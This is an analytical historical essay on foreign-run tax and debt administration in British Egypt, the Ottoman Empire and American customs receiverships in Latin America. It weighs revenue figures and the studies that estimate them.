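The fall in the debt is less impressive than it looks, because Cromer's total for the end of 1906 leaves out £8.76 million of Egyptian bonds held by the Egyptian treasury and the Caisse. The government intended to sell these bonds to pay for public works. With them included, the debt was £96.2 million, almost exactly what it had been in 1883, when private investors held all of it. The government had meanwhile sold much of the land that Ismail had accumulated and paid off most of the loans secured on it, but new borrowing had replaced those loans.

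Cromer's figures for public works and reserves are better evidence of careful management. Over twenty years the government spent £E19.3 million on railways, canals and public buildings and borrowed only £E3.6 million of it. The government and the Caisse also held reserves of £E14.1 million, all from revenue, though these may have included some of the bonds.

### Honest accounts, water and cotton

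Cromer gave two explanations for this recovery. In his chapter on finance, he traced every other reform to honest financial administration in a naturally rich country with an industrious population. In the next chapter, he wrote that spending £1.8 million of borrowed money on irrigation and drainage had probably done more for Egypt's prosperity than any other single cause.

The two explanations are compatible, because a corrupt ministry might have wasted the £1.8 million. But the irrigation work needed capital and engineering as well as honesty. British engineers from India repaired the Barrage, a dam on the Nile designed by a French engineer. Ali Mubarak, the Egyptian minister of public works, had opposed the repair and wanted to install expensive pumps. On a visit to the works, he told Cromer that he had not been there for 27 years. The engineers also dug canals and drains, and when the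 river was low they made landowners take water in turn, so the powerful could no longer take their neighbours' share. Within ten years the cotton crop had trebled.

Irrigation also provides the best argument that Egyptians welcomed British administration for its competence. Peasants could see whether water reached their fields, though they had no way to judge the national accounts. Cromer believed that the engineers won over Egyptian opinion very quickly, which is more plausible than most of his claims about what Egyptians thought.

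Cromer did not work out how much of the extra revenue came from larger crops, higher prices or foreign investment. Jakes points out that Egypt was already a major cotton exporter before the British arrived. When the treasury began to show a surplus, landowners asked for lower taxes because the price of their produce had fallen. The value of the cotton crop rose in the later boom, but by then British policy was also drawing in European capital. New banks and mortgage companies opened, land prices soared, and investors in Cairo and Alexandria traded company shares at rapidly rising prices.

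Comparing 1883 with 1906 exaggerates the growth in revenue. In 1883 Egypt was recovering from an invasion and close to a second bankruptcy, while 1906 was the last full year before a financial crash. Revenue would probably have risen under a less capable government too. Since tax rates were falling, most of the increase must have come from a larger economy and not from stricter collection. Honest administration better explains what happened to the money after it was collected, since Ismail had also ruled a rich cotton country and left it bankrupt.

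### Low taxes as a source of consent

Cromer counted on taxpayers, more than any other group, to welcome a foreign administration. In *Modern Egypt* he wrote that some people thought most "voiceless Egyptians" preferred good administration to national government, while others thought they preferred a defective government run by their own countrymen. He recommended a compromise. He was more certain in *Abbas II* (1915), where he argued that only material interests could connect rulers and subjects who did not share a race, language or religion, and that light taxes were by far the most important of these. He claimed that because taxes had been low, "no general discontent" had prevailed in Egypt, even when nationalist newspapers were free to stir it up. He acknowledged that the British garrisons also counted for much.

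Jakes calls this view colonial economism. Its adherents believed that Egyptians understood their own material interests but could not reason about the public good. They concluded that the government should help peasants grow richer and could safely keep them out of politics. Jakes argues that British officials built this belief into their policies. They promoted irrigation, lower taxes and farm credit while closing off the limited opportunities for political participation that had existed under the khedives. He considers the damage to local politics one of the most lasting and harmful results of British rule. Cromer partly conceded the point, acknowledging that the provincial councils had never met more than once a year, because each meeting required a decree from the khedive. He proposed reforming them only shortly before he left.

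Officials who assume that people care only about money will read any rise in income as approval. In December 1905, Ahmad Hilmi wrote in the nationalist newspaper *al-Liwa* about the official habit of answering political complaints with figures on wealth, which he called "gilded speech". He and other nationalists argued that prosperity was no substitute for sovereignty.

Nobody polled the Egyptians, and much of the official evidence about them passed through Cromer's hands. According to Jakes, Cromer controlled the annual reports closely, forbade his subordinates to disagree with him in public, and ordered the consulate to burn his papers after he left. Nationalist newspapers give a different view, but it is mainly that of educated townspeople, and Cromer dismissed the nationalists as unrepresentative. Neither side had a reliable way of knowing what most peasants thought.

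Cromer recorded that when he toured remote parts of Upper Egypt in 1889, villagers asked him most often for a school. His government had put tax relief ahead of schooling. It spent £E81,000 on education in 1890, compared with £E29,000 a year in the chaos of the late 1870s and about £E70,000 under the British and French controllers. By 1906 it was spending £E305,000, still only 2.5 per cent of all expenditure, while its own reserve fund held £E11 million.

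Cromer blamed the shortage of money on the Caisse and on the need to reduce taxes first. This is a fair excuse for the 1880s but a weaker one for 1906. The Muslim reformer Muhammad Abduh, Egypt's senior religious jurist, seemed to support a harsher explanation, that the British discouraged learning to keep Egyptians dependent. Cromer indignantly denied this. Yet in 1915 he still warned against any expansion of schooling that would require burdensome taxes, and he doubted that schools alone could ever make Egyptians capable of governing themselves.

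### From the crash of 1907 to the rising of 1919

In the spring of 1907 Egypt was among the first countries to suffer in a worldwide financial crisis. Jakes argues that the preceding boom had already widened the rural inequality that British officials had promised to reduce. The new banks had no particular commitment to cotton farming and moved their money whenever they found a higher return. The crash strengthened the nationalists' case against the occupation but also complicated it, because some of them concluded that political independence would not be enough and that Egypt needed its own institutions to protect it from swings in foreign capital.

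Cromer left Egypt that May. His position had also suffered from the Denshawai affair of 1906, when a special court sentenced villagers to be hanged or flogged after a clash with British officers. He later admitted that the sentences had been too severe. His successor, Sir Eldon Gorst, gave the khedive and the Egyptian ministers more freedom and kept British guidance to a minimum. After Gorst's death in 1911, Lord Kitchener brought back direct control.

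Cromer thought these four years were a fair test and had proved that Egyptians could not yet manage so complicated a government. Country Studies gives a political reason for the failure: the nationalists would not compromise on independence, and the British treated any concession as a sign of weakness. An earlier test supports Cromer's view better. From 1885 the British left the justice ministry to the Egyptians for about five years. In that time special commissions under provincial governors tortured witnesses and condemned 700 or 800 people, many on hopelessly weak evidence. This is evidence of a low N in the dismissal condition, at least for the courts in the 1880s. We can infer little from it about what Egyptians could have done thirty years later with proper training.

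In January 1915 Cromer wrote that there had never been a serious danger of Egyptian affairs getting out of hand. Britain had imposed martial law two months earlier and had since declared Egypt a protectorate. Foreign Office correspondence with Sir R. Wingate shows that two Egyptian ministers had resigned by January 1919. That spring people in the towns and the countryside rose against British rule.

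The peasants' part in the rising did the most damage to Cromer's theory, because low taxes and plentiful water should have kept them loyal. But the rising came after more than four years of war. The Press Association's *Reform in Egypt* also reports that President Wilson's Fourteen Points had raised hopes of self-determination, and that new men unfamiliar with Cromer's methods had replaced many experienced British officials. The rising therefore shows that any goodwill the administration had earned from the peasants was not enough to keep the countryside quiet under strain, but it does not show what they had thought of the administration in 1906.

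### Who could have replaced the British

After the rising, the British government sent a commission of inquiry, the Special Mission to Egypt, under Lord Milner. The nationalists boycotted it. Milner had been a senior finance official in Cairo under Cromer and had written a book praising British work in Egypt, so his mission's criticisms of the administration are especially credible.

Cromer said that British policy had always been to limit the number of Europeans and prepare Egyptians for senior posts. By his figures, the number of European officials rose by 81 per cent between 1896 and 1906, from 690 to 1,252, and the number of Egyptians by 42 per cent, from 8,444 to 12,027. He called this "eloquent testimony" that the government had strictly controlled European appointments, even though the number of Europeans had grown faster. More than half of the additional Europeans, however, worked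 for the railways, over which the government had little control until 1904.

Such claims were difficult to check. When a member of Parliament asked for the numbers of British and Egyptian officials since 1900, the reply in Hansard (1919) was that the Egyptian government had kept no regular statistics by nationality and that the only comparative figures were Cromer's. The historical thesis *In Egyptian service* describes the workings of the British administration as deliberately ambiguous and says the number of British officials peaked at more than 1,600 in 1919.

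According to totals gathered for Milner's mission (Hansard, 1920), Egyptians made up 21,662 of the 25,020 officials on permanent or contract terms, and the British only 1,546. But the average British salary was about £E470 a year, compared with about £E130 for Egyptians. The Special Mission to Egypt also compared higher posts, paying £E800 or more, in 1905 and 1920, but the results are approximate because the records were poor.

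| Share of higher posts | 1905 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| British | 42.2% | 59.3% |
| Other foreign | 30.1% | 17.6% |

The British gained senior posts mostly at the expense of other foreigners, but the Egyptian share of those posts also fell, over fifteen years in which it should have risen. Egyptians increased their share of the lower posts over the same period. As in the Chinese customs service, foreigners kept most of the posts in which local staff could have learned to direct the work.

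One reason foreigners held so many posts was an appointment rule. A department had to ask the Council of Ministers before creating a post for a foreigner, but it could replace a departing foreigner with another without asking. The number of foreign posts could therefore easily rise but seldom fell, even if no official intended to hold Egyptians back. The Special Mission to Egypt found the complaint that there were too many British officials "substantially justified", and concluded that the administration had not made enough effort to train Egyptians for the most responsible positions.

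The mission thought the schools had added to the problem by producing too many young men with examination certificates and little real education, all looking for government jobs. *Political Effects of Educational Policy in Egypt* traces the schools' narrow purpose of preparing students for government jobs back to Muhammad Ali, who ruled Egypt in the early nineteenth century. The British kept that purpose when they took over.

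Egyptian administrative capacity was weaker in some parts of the government than in others. Egyptians served as provincial governors and judges, which gave them more than a third of the posts paying between £E1,200 and £E1,499. In the ministries of finance, education, public works, agriculture and communications, they held only 31 of the 231 higher posts. An Egyptian government that dismissed its foreign officials in 1920 could have policed the country and run its courts, but would have struggled to manage its treasury, railways and canals.

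The Milner Mission recommended that Britain negotiate a treaty recognising Egypt's independence. Its members thought Egyptian ministers would want to keep the British officials they respected and to hire others as capable. They worried less that ministers would dismiss these officials than that the officials might leave, because many would not want to work under ministers with real power to dismiss them.

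## The Ottoman Public Debt Administration, 1881–1923

Unlike the British officials in Egypt, the Ottoman debt council had no occupying army behind it. Yet in the decades after the 1881 settlement, the Ottoman government gave it many more taxes to collect than the settlement required. The terms of these transfers suggest that the government mainly wanted cheaper loans, and was less influenced by how well the foreign collectors did the work.

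### The Decree of Muharrem

The Ottoman government defaulted on its foreign debt in 1875, then lost territory and revenue in a war with Russia in 1877–78. Largely shut out of European markets, the government borrowed at up to 24 per cent from the Galata bankers, named after a district of Istanbul. In November 1879 it let these bankers and the Imperial Ottoman Bank, which British and French investors owned, collect six taxes to repay themselves. Foreign bondholders protested because the government had already pledged some of the same taxes to them.

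The government then invited the bondholders' delegates to Istanbul, and on 20 December 1881 it issued the Decree of Muharrem. According to Birdal's *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt* (2010), the decree reduced a defaulted debt of £252.8 million to £106.4 million, including an allowance for unpaid interest. That is a cut of 58 per cent, although Ecchia's *The economic policy of the Ottoman Empire (1876-1922)* (2010) puts it at almost half. In exchange, the government gave up the salt and tobacco monopolies, the stamp and spirits taxes, the fish tax of Istanbul and the silk tithe of certain districts until the debt was paid off. It also gave up payments due from Bulgaria, Eastern Rumelia and Cyprus.

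The local bankers had first claim on the money, at 590,000 Ottoman liras a year (£1 was worth 1.1 liras). Four fifths of the rest went to interest and one fifth to repaying the debt. The treasury would get a surplus only if the taxes yielded more than 5 per cent of the reduced debt in a year, which was unlikely.

The government accepted these terms partly because it feared a commission answerable to foreign governments more than a council chosen by bondholders. The Congress of Berlin, at which the European powers revised the peace with Russia in 1878, had recommended such a commission to supervise Ottoman finances. The government was also desperate for new loans. Early in 1881 even the palace cooks were on strike over unpaid wages. Birdal adds that the sultan, Abdülhamid II, was used to tax farming and could let someone else take the blame for unpopular taxes.

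### Ottoman directors, foreign inspectors

The council had seven seats. Bondholders' organisations or banks filled most of them, the Rome Chamber of Commerce chose the Italian delegate, and the Ottoman government had its own delegate. Birdal counts two French seats, while Ecchia assigns one of these to the Imperial Ottoman Bank. The government could send a commissioner to meetings and inspect the books, but it could not interfere in operations, and disputes went to arbitration.

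In its first year the administration employed 5,704 officers, of whom only 88 were foreigners. Edgar Vincent, the delegate of the British, Dutch and Belgian bondholders, thought that foreign tax collectors would provoke an uprising like the recent one in Egypt, so he left Ottoman directors in charge of the provincial offices. Foreign inspectors reported irregularities to the council and helped the directors when asked, but had orders not to interfere in daily business. In China's customs service, by contrast, foreigners were in charge at every port.

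The administration also paid its staff adequately and on time, which was unusual. Blaisdell (1929), in *The Background of the Borrowing*, describes Ottoman officials before 1875 whose salaries were usually in arrears and who lived on bribes. He thought Turks made good public servants if they had regular pay, close supervision and few chances to steal. In its report for 1883, the administration estimated that about fifty people applied for every vacancy in Istanbul. These applicants are among the clearest examples of Ottoman subjects who welcomed the administration, though they wanted a salary from it.

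### Salt, silk, stamps and spirits

Salt was the most valuable tax the administration collected directly. By some estimates, smugglers sold about half as much salt as the state monopoly. The administration cut its prices where smuggling was worst and kept those districts better supplied. It also rented saltworks on Samos and Crete that smugglers had been using as bases. Later it opened depots at railway stations, where salt cost 25 per cent less, and built a port on the Red Sea to ship salt to India. By 1908–09 exports brought in 100,000 liras a year.

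A disease called pébrine had ruined the silkworms around Bursa. Merchants had tried to introduce Louis Pasteur's method of breeding healthy eggs but failed, partly because their neighbours' diseased eggs spread the infection again. On Pasteur's advice, the administration hired Kevork Torkomyan, an Ottoman Armenian who had studied in Montpellier, and founded a school to teach the method. The administration also required silk raisers to obtain a licence and inspected the eggs on sale. By 1908 the school had awarded 919 diplomas.

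The silk tithe rose almost tenfold in the administration's districts, but nearly fourteenfold in the empire as a whole over the same years. Birdal thinks the administration's methods spread to other regions. They probably did, but silkworm egg importers in Beirut kept the institute out of their city, and world demand for raw silk was booming. The administration deserves credit for curing the silkworm disease around Bursa, but hardly for the whole tenfold rise.

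Revenue from stamps on contracts and official documents grew as the administration revised the rates and enforced the law. Foreigners and many Ottoman subjects under foreign protection refused to pay until 1904. When their exemption ended, revenue rose by 54 per cent in a year. The bondholders' council had lobbied for this change against the wishes of foreign embassies, because it lost money whenever a French or British merchant paid nothing.

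Spirits were harder to develop, because most Muslims drank little or no alcohol and the trade treaties favoured imports. The duty was 8 per cent on foreign wine and 15 per cent on local wine. The administration helped growers fight phylloxera, an insect pest of vines, and from 1896 gave tax privileges to brewers, who opened the empire's first beer factories.

| Revenue | Period | Increase |
|---|---|---|
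| Silk tithe in the administration's districts | 1881–82 to 1907–08 | 893% |
| Stamp tax | 1881 to 1914 | 334% |
| Spirits tax | 1881 to 1912 | 138% |
| Salt, silk, stamps, spirits and fish together | thirty years from 1881 | 176% |
| Taxes the treasury collected itself | 1880–82 to 1913–14 | 94% |

The last row, calculated from Ecchia's figures, is a rough guide to what Ottoman officials achieved over about the same period. The administration did better, but the treasury's revenue also nearly doubled while the empire was losing territory. The taxes differed too, since the treasury depended heavily on harvests. Birdal concedes that without reliable figures from before 1879, nobody can measure how much the administration improved collection.

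Some of the difference came from what each collector was willing to do. Ottoman officials could have chased salt smugglers in poor districts, but they often accepted lost revenue to avoid unrest. The administration had no such responsibility to the population. It also had better methods, such as double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction as both a debit and a credit and makes fraud easier to detect. The finance ministry considered the same system in 1880 but lacked the trained staff to adopt it until the 1910s.

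Collection costs varied with the tax. At Istanbul's fish auctions the administration took 20 per cent of the price as tax and another 3 per cent for expenses, or 15 liras in costs for every 100 in tax. The tobacco tithe was cheaper to collect, because after 1884 growers had to bring their crop to central warehouses that someone else paid for.

### The tobacco company

The warehouses belonged to the Régie, a private company that took over the tobacco monopoly in 1884. Tobacco had been the administration's most valuable tax, bringing in about 35 per cent of its revenue. Yet the administration, which represented European creditors, revived tax farming by handing the monopoly to a consortium led by the Imperial Ottoman Bank for 750,000 liras a year and a share of any profits.

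The Régie closed the empire's 300 to 450 private tobacco factories and replaced them with 12 of its own. It licensed growers, banned very small plots, bought tobacco at low prices and sold it at high ones. Within about five years, the number of growers fell from 226,700 to 101,300. Many of those who remained sold to smugglers, who offered two or three times the company's price. In 1890 the Régie sold six million kilograms of tobacco, while smugglers sold an estimated 12 to 13 million. Its armed guards, the *kolcus*, became notorious for their brutality, and Birdal writes that people held them responsible for more than 20,000 deaths.

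All this brought the bondholders very little. Between 1884 and 1914 the company paid the administration an average of 762,000 liras a year, only 12,000 more than the administration itself had collected in 1882–83. The Ottoman treasury did even worse, receiving 79,083 liras as its share of the profits in 1903–04, less than a third of what the company spent on surveillance.

An Ottoman report of 1890 argued that the government's tobacco revenue would rise by more than half under state control. This is a rare Ottoman estimate of N, the term in the dismissal condition for what a local replacement would yield. The report's author had as much reason to overestimate N as the foreign collectors had to underestimate it, but the Régie's results make the claim believable.

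### Extra taxes in exchange for cheaper loans

By 1898 the administration was collecting over £1 million a year more from taxes outside the decree than from those the decree had given it. The government had handed over most of these extra taxes to secure new loans or railway contracts. It took out 25 foreign loans between 1881 and 1914, and the administration supervised the revenue pledged for 18 of them. The government also guaranteed to make up any shortfall in foreign railway companies' receipts, and the companies insisted that the administration supervise the taxes behind this guarantee, usually the tithes of districts along the line.

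The government often took the initiative. In the mid-1890s the British bondholders questioned in their annual report whether the council should keep lending its name to new loans, since the government was pledging revenue it could hardly spare. The customs surcharge of 1907, however, required the consent of the European powers. It raised import duty from 8 to 11 per cent, and the administration collected the extra money. A quarter went to the debt, and the powers required the government to spend the rest on reforms in Macedonia.

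Borrowing became much cheaper. Birdal compared the yield on each new Ottoman loan with that of British government bonds, then among the safest investments.

| | Loans of 1854–77 | Loans of 1881–1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra yield over British bonds | 5.7 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of face value the government received | 53.7% | 88.4% |

On a loan of £10 million, a difference of 3.6 percentage points saved the government £360,000 a year. Dismissing the administration would have put that saving at risk, so the saving raised L, the loss from more expensive credit or reprisals.

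Birdal attributes the fall in Ottoman borrowing costs to the administration's published accounts, its direct control of the taxes, and the threat that creditor governments would act if the Ottomans broke the agreement. Only the first two have much to do with competence. The decree had also wiped out more than half of the defaulted debt, which would have made any borrower safer to lend to, and the years up to 1901 were relatively peaceful, so the comparison cannot show how much of the saving came from honest collection.

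The government showed its attitude more clearly when no loan was at stake, by repeatedly cutting into the administration's revenue. In 1885–86 it transferred the duties on passports and travel permits from the administration to the police, then returned them with compensation in 1888 after a dispute. It exempted Istanbul newspapers from the stamp tax, which cost the administration about 10,000 liras a year. It also issued its own stamp, to help Muslim refugees, for documents that already carried the administration's stamps. These actions suggest that it did not admire the administration's tax collecting for its own sake.

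The government therefore relied on the administration willingly, but mostly for its good reputation with lenders. The government could also earn some of that trust itself. After the Young Turk revolution of 1908 restored the constitution, the finance ministry worked with a French expert, Laurent, to publish a reliable budget for 1909–10. The government then borrowed seven million liras on very favourable terms.

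### Two treasuries

Foreign control made loans cheaper but tied up much of the state's income. By 1910–11 the debt took more than 32 per cent of state revenue. According to Ecchia, between 1882 and 1913 the government paid its foreign creditors an average of £3.7 million a year and received £1.8 million in new loans. She argues that easy credit weakened the government's incentive to reform its finances and encouraged reckless borrowing. By the early 1910s the government was again close to default.

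Until 1903 the government also received almost no surplus, however much the administration raised its revenue. An amendment that year fixed the yearly payment on the old debt and gave the treasury 75 per cent of any revenue above it. F, the surplus in the dismissal condition, was therefore close to zero for two decades, yet the administration survived. One reason is that it made credit cheaper for the government. Another is that the government feared the powers, since a French member of the council wrote that any breach of the decree would justify their "immediate intervention".

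By 1912 the administration had more employees than the Ottoman finance ministry. George Young, whose collection of Ottoman laws Blaisdell quotes, wrote in the early 1900s that the ministry had become "a correspondence and accounting bureau". He blamed the debt administration only in part. In 1900 Abdülhamid had also put the ministry under a financial commission of his own, and other ministers spent money outside its control. The public was angriest at the Régie. Tobacco growers rioted in several towns, and the Young Turk press campaigned against the company as a foreign drain on the country.

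The council had its own reasons to continue. Its powers lasted until the debt was repaid, so every new loan placed under its supervision gave it more work and probably prolonged its existence. Several delegates also sat on the boards of railway companies, and the council usually took the companies' side in disputes with the government. At other times its interests matched the government's. *Ottoman Borrowing in the Pre-OPDA Period* recounts that both repeatedly asked the foreign powers to allow a further rise in import duties, which came only in 1914.

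### The difference a cooperative government made

The administration could not stop smuggling without Ottoman police, courts and ships. In 1892 the government sent cruisers to patrol the Black Sea to keep out cholera from Russian ports. The patrols also kept out smugglers, and the administration's salt revenue in the region rose by about 50 per cent within a year, although its own methods had not changed.

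The government had little reason to provide such help while it gained nothing from higher yields. In 1903 it promised to do more against salt smuggling in return for a share of the surplus. After 1908 the Young Turks also acted against tobacco smugglers and enforced the stamp law more strictly. Revenues rose, although higher export prices for tobacco had also made smuggling less attractive. Ottoman cooperation therefore explains part of the later revenue that seems to reflect foreign competence.

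The economic historian Ali Coşkun Tunçer found a similar pattern when he compared the Ottoman Empire, Egypt, Serbia and Greece in *Sovereign Debt and International Financial Control* (2015). He connected the results of foreign control with how far each host government cooperated. But the four arrangements also differed in other ways. Britain occupied Egypt, and official representatives of foreign governments sat on the Greek commission, whereas the Ottoman council formally answered to private bondholders. The Black Sea patrols are clearer evidence of the effect of cooperation, because the collectors and the tax stayed the same while the government's help changed.

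### War, Lausanne and the Turkish state monopolies

For more than thirty years, through several wars and a revolution, the Ottoman government never formally tried to escape the decree. The First World War divided its main creditors into allies (Germany and Austria-Hungary) and enemies (Britain and France). The government used the opportunity to abolish the capitulations, the treaties that gave foreigners legal and tax privileges, and in 1916 it introduced its own tariff. After the Ottoman defeat, the Allies occupied Istanbul and restored the old duties, but the Turkish nationalists rejected them.

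The debt administration outlasted the sultanate. On 1 March 1923 it was still responsible for the loans under the decree and more than 56 million liras of other loans, while the government managed only 25 million. That summer the Treaty of Lausanne confirmed the end of the capitulations and divided the Ottoman debt among the empire's successor states. Turkey still had to pay its share, but foreign creditors no longer collected its taxes. The threat of reprisals was much weaker because the nationalists had won a war against powers that the old government had feared to provoke.

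The new republic could evidently do the work. In February 1925 its parliament abolished the Régie and nationalised the tobacco monopoly. The Young Turk press had wanted to bring back private factories, but the state kept the Régie's organisation and ran it. It later built on what the debt administration and the Régie had left to create Tekel, the state monopoly for tobacco, salt and spirits and the largest state enterprise of the early republic.

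The foreign agencies had made this easier by hiring Ottoman subjects. By 1899 Ottoman subjects held 96 per cent of the Régie's posts and 85 per cent of its administrative ones, and Ottoman directors had run the debt administration's provincial offices from the start. Vincent had adopted that policy to avoid a revolt, but it also gave local officials the experience they would need to replace the foreigners. It is harder to judge whether the republic collected revenue as efficiently, because it governed a much smaller territory after a decade of war.

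## Foreign customs collectors in Latin America and Persia, 1898–1941

The success of China's customs service and the Ottoman debt administration suggested that foreigners were better tax collectors. American officials tested that idea in Latin America, where they took over customs houses or treasuries in eight countries in the first three decades of the twentieth century. In most of these countries, revenue did not rise. In Persia, Belgian officials brought in much more customs revenue, but protesters still forced out their chief.

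### The American theory

According to *Fiscal Receiverships and Charter Cities* (Arroyo and Maurer, 2013), American leaders at the turn of the twentieth century blamed the instability of Latin American governments on officials who stole or mismanaged revenue. They thought the resulting shortage of money led governments to seize property and default. They expected that an American in charge of customs, owing nothing to local politicians, could dismiss dishonest clerks and rewrite the office's rules. As revenue rose, lenders would charge less and the government could pay for public works. The economy would then grow and bring in more revenue, until the state was stable enough to manage without help.

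In their later study *When Interventions Fail*, the economists Abad and Maurer (2021) argue that Washington mainly wanted to keep Germany out of the region and cared little about collecting debts. American governments even encouraged some of these countries to default.

The theory is fairly easy to test because the host governments usually kept the power to set tax rates. If the rates and the volume of trade stayed the same, a more honest and efficient customs office should have collected more revenue.

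### The Dominican receivership of 1905

The Dominican Republic got almost all its revenue from customs duties. Around 1900, according to Country Studies, the government pledged 40 per cent of them to its foreign debt. This angered the San Domingo Improvement Company, an American firm that had lent large sums to an earlier ruler. By 1904 the country was in its fifth year of civil war, and rebels fought for the customs houses because whoever held a port could collect its duties.

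Early in 1905 the Dominican and American governments agreed on a treaty for Americans to run the Dominican customs, but the US Senate did not approve it. In March the Dominican finance minister proposed going ahead without the treaty. An Italian warship was in the harbour to press for payment of Italian claims, and President Morales wanted an agreement at once.

The finance minister had hoped to give up much less. In *Minister Dawson to the Secretary of State*, the American envoy, Dawson (1905), reported that the minister wanted a single American in each port to check the Dominican officials' work and receive the money. He also suggested that the Americans collect only the creditors' share. Dawson replied that nobody could yet define the receivers' powers exactly and that Washington would accept only its own terms, and the minister stopped arguing. His government had asked for the receivership,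 but it had little say in the terms because creditors and rebels were threatening it.

The interim arrangement began on 1 April 1905 and worked as follows:

1. The Dominican president appointed an American receiver, whom the American president had nominated, to collect the duties at every port.
2. The receiver paid 45 per cent of the revenue, after agreed deductions, to the Dominican government for its running costs.
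3. He deposited the creditors' share in a New York bank, to await a permanent settlement.
4. The creditors took no further action in the meantime.

Most of the foreign creditors accepted these terms, though the Improvement Company held out.

George Colton, a retired American colonel, took charge of Dominican customs and found that nobody was patrolling the border with Haiti. The Americans organised a mounted guard of 118 Dominicans under five American commanders. They paid most of the men $300 a year, about three times a Dominican soldier's wage. They also bought four armed motor boats to catch smugglers at sea. Deputy receivers had to send samples from every cargo to the head office so it could check how they had classified the goods. Importers could appeal to the tariff court, but they won only one of 36 cases in the first twenty months.

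The receiver's report on the first 28 months (U.S. State Department, 1907) recorded $6.85 million in collections. The Dominican government received $2.9 million, and $3.15 million went to New York. The receiver put the cost of collection at 3.6 cents per dollar, less than at most of the main American ports. Including the border guard and the boats, which he left out, raises the cost to 6.8 cents, although some of this money bought equipment that would last for years.

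His only figure for earlier revenue was just over $40 million for the forty years before 1905, or about $1 million a year. The receivership collected $2.9 million a year, but a forty-year average is a poor guide to what Dominican officials could have collected in 1905. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of good management from the effect of peace. The Spectator (1905) had reported that armed American vessels would protect the collectors, and that people expected the rebels to hold off because there would be no money to take. A revolt in January 1906 did collapse after two weeks for lack of funds.

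Arroyo and Maurer explain the Dominican success in the same way. Rebels had regularly raided the customs houses for money, and most of the attacks stopped once there were Americans inside and gunboats offshore. Even a dishonest receiver would have collected more under that protection. The new border guard and the cargo checks probably helped as well, but nobody can say how much.

Some Dominican politicians welcomed the result. The foreign minister, Emiliano Tejera, praised the arrangement in 1906 and credited it with the failure of the revolt. The receiver quoted him and added that the Dominican government had not made a single complaint. Yet in 1907, when a treaty was about to replace the interim arrangement, the Dominican Congress passed a law that would have reduced the receiver's role. According to US State Department correspondence, officials called *interventores* examined goods and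 decided the duty, and they had been working as the receiver's deputies. Under the new law, the receiver would collect the duties they set. The Congress was trying to take back assessment and leave collection to the foreigners, the reverse of the division of work in China's treaty ports.

The receivership did not end the fighting for long. Rebels found money in the countryside instead, and in 1911 they killed the president. The American collectors abandoned their posts when violence broke out. In 1916, when Americans had been running the customs for eleven years, American marines landed and the receiver also took over internal taxes. The U.S. Naval Institute's *United States Occupation Dominican Republic* (1925) describes a treasury in chaos at the time, with a cash deficit of $14,234.63, salaries months in arrears and thousands of creditors demanding payment.

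### Revenue in eight countries

The United States set up seven more receiverships in Latin America. The table summarises Arroyo and Maurer's account of how each began and what happened to revenue.

| Country and year control began or was agreed | How the Americans came | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic, 1905 | At the government's request | Rose when rebel raids stopped |
| Cuba, 1906 | By military intervention | Customs revenue did not rise |
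| Nicaragua, 1911 | At the request of a government that came to power with American help | Did not rise |
| Haiti, 1915 | By military intervention | Little or no improvement |
| Panama, 1918 | Under American pressure | Recovered along with trade after the war |
| Peru, 1921 | At the president's request | Customs revenue stayed below its earlier peak |
| Bolivia, 1922 | Under American pressure, as a condition of a loan | Rose, mainly through new taxes and a tin boom |
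| Ecuador, 1927 | At the request of a military government seeking recognition | No success reported |

Arroyo and Maurer also tried to measure the average effect. They collected figures for 18 countries between 1899 and 1931 and estimated this equation:

**log(revenue) = country effect + year effect + β × receivership + other factors**

The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as Argentina being richer than Nicaragua, and the year effect accounts for shocks that hit every country at once. The other factors include the First World War and the prices of imports and exports. The coefficient β then measures how far a country's revenue departed from its usual level while Americans ran the office.

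For customs revenue, β ranged from −2.08 to −1.11, depending on which other factors the equation included. Because the equation uses natural logarithms, even the estimate closest to zero implies that customs revenue fell by about two thirds (e^−1.11 ≈ 0.33).

Falling revenue may have led to the receiverships, so Arroyo and Maurer allowed for each country's revenue trend over the three years before the Americans arrived. The estimates barely changed. They then used instruments, factors that made a receivership more likely but that should not have affected revenue in any other way. These were the sailing distance to New York, new loans from American banks, and American ownership of mines, oilfields or plantations. With these instruments, the estimated falls in revenue were even larger.

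| Study and method | Coefficient | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, customs revenue, ordinary estimates | −2.08 to −1.11 | −87% to −67% |
| 2013, customs revenue, with instruments | −3.40 to −2.19 | −97% to −89% |
| 2013, total revenue, largest estimate with instruments | −5.10 | −99% |
| 2021, customs revenue per head, ordinary estimate | −0.19 | −17% |
| 2021, the same, only countries where the US intervened | −0.16 | −14% |
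| 2021, customs revenue per head, with an instrument | −1.38 | −75% |

The 2013 estimates are too large to believe. A government that lost 97 per cent of its customs revenue could hardly have functioned, and the country histories in the same paper record no such loss. They mostly describe revenue that failed to grow. Peru's customs receipts, for example, recovered from a low in 1921–22 but did not pass their earlier peak.

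The paper's test of trade makes the estimates harder to accept. Arroyo and Maurer found no significant fall in trade with the United States under the receiverships, and concluded that the amount available to collect had not shrunk. If so, the Americans must have failed to collect a great deal of the duty owed. If local officials had been collecting 75 of every 100 dollars due, roughly what the head of Bolivia's customs estimated for his own service, a fall of two thirds would mean the Americans collected only 25. Trade with other countries may have shrunk, since Arroyo and Maurer later found that intervention diverted trade towards the United States, but only an enormous drop would explain such a gap.

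The estimates may instead reflect differences in country size. Typical customs revenue was more than four times higher in the countries that never had a receivership, which included Argentina and Brazil, than in those that did. The country effects should have removed that difference, but the estimates are suspiciously close to it.

The instruments have weaknesses too. A country's distance from New York changed only when the Panama Canal opened fully, around the time of the 1921 recession. That recession may have hit mineral exporters on the Pacific coast especially hard. American mines could also affect revenue directly, through their exports and the taxes they paid or avoided.

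The later study by Abad and Maurer gives a more plausible figure, a fall of about 17 per cent in the first year. It also counts countries where the United States only stationed troops, but Abad and Maurer report that the results hold without them. They controlled for income, rainfall, export and import prices and whether a country had a modern navy, but list no country effects. The fall is 14 per cent when the comparison includes only countries where the United States intervened at some point, which leaves out Argentina and Brazil. The instrumental-variable estimate, which this time uses distance to Hamburg, is again implausibly large at 75 per cent. Between the two studies, *Foreign intervention can bring stability…but stability is overrated* (Abad and Maurer, 2019) stated the finding more cautiously, saying that the efficiency of customs collection did not improve and appeared to have fallen.

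The evidence supports the claim that American receivers did not usually raise revenue. It is much weaker on whether they reduced revenue, and it cannot be used to estimate the size of any reduction.

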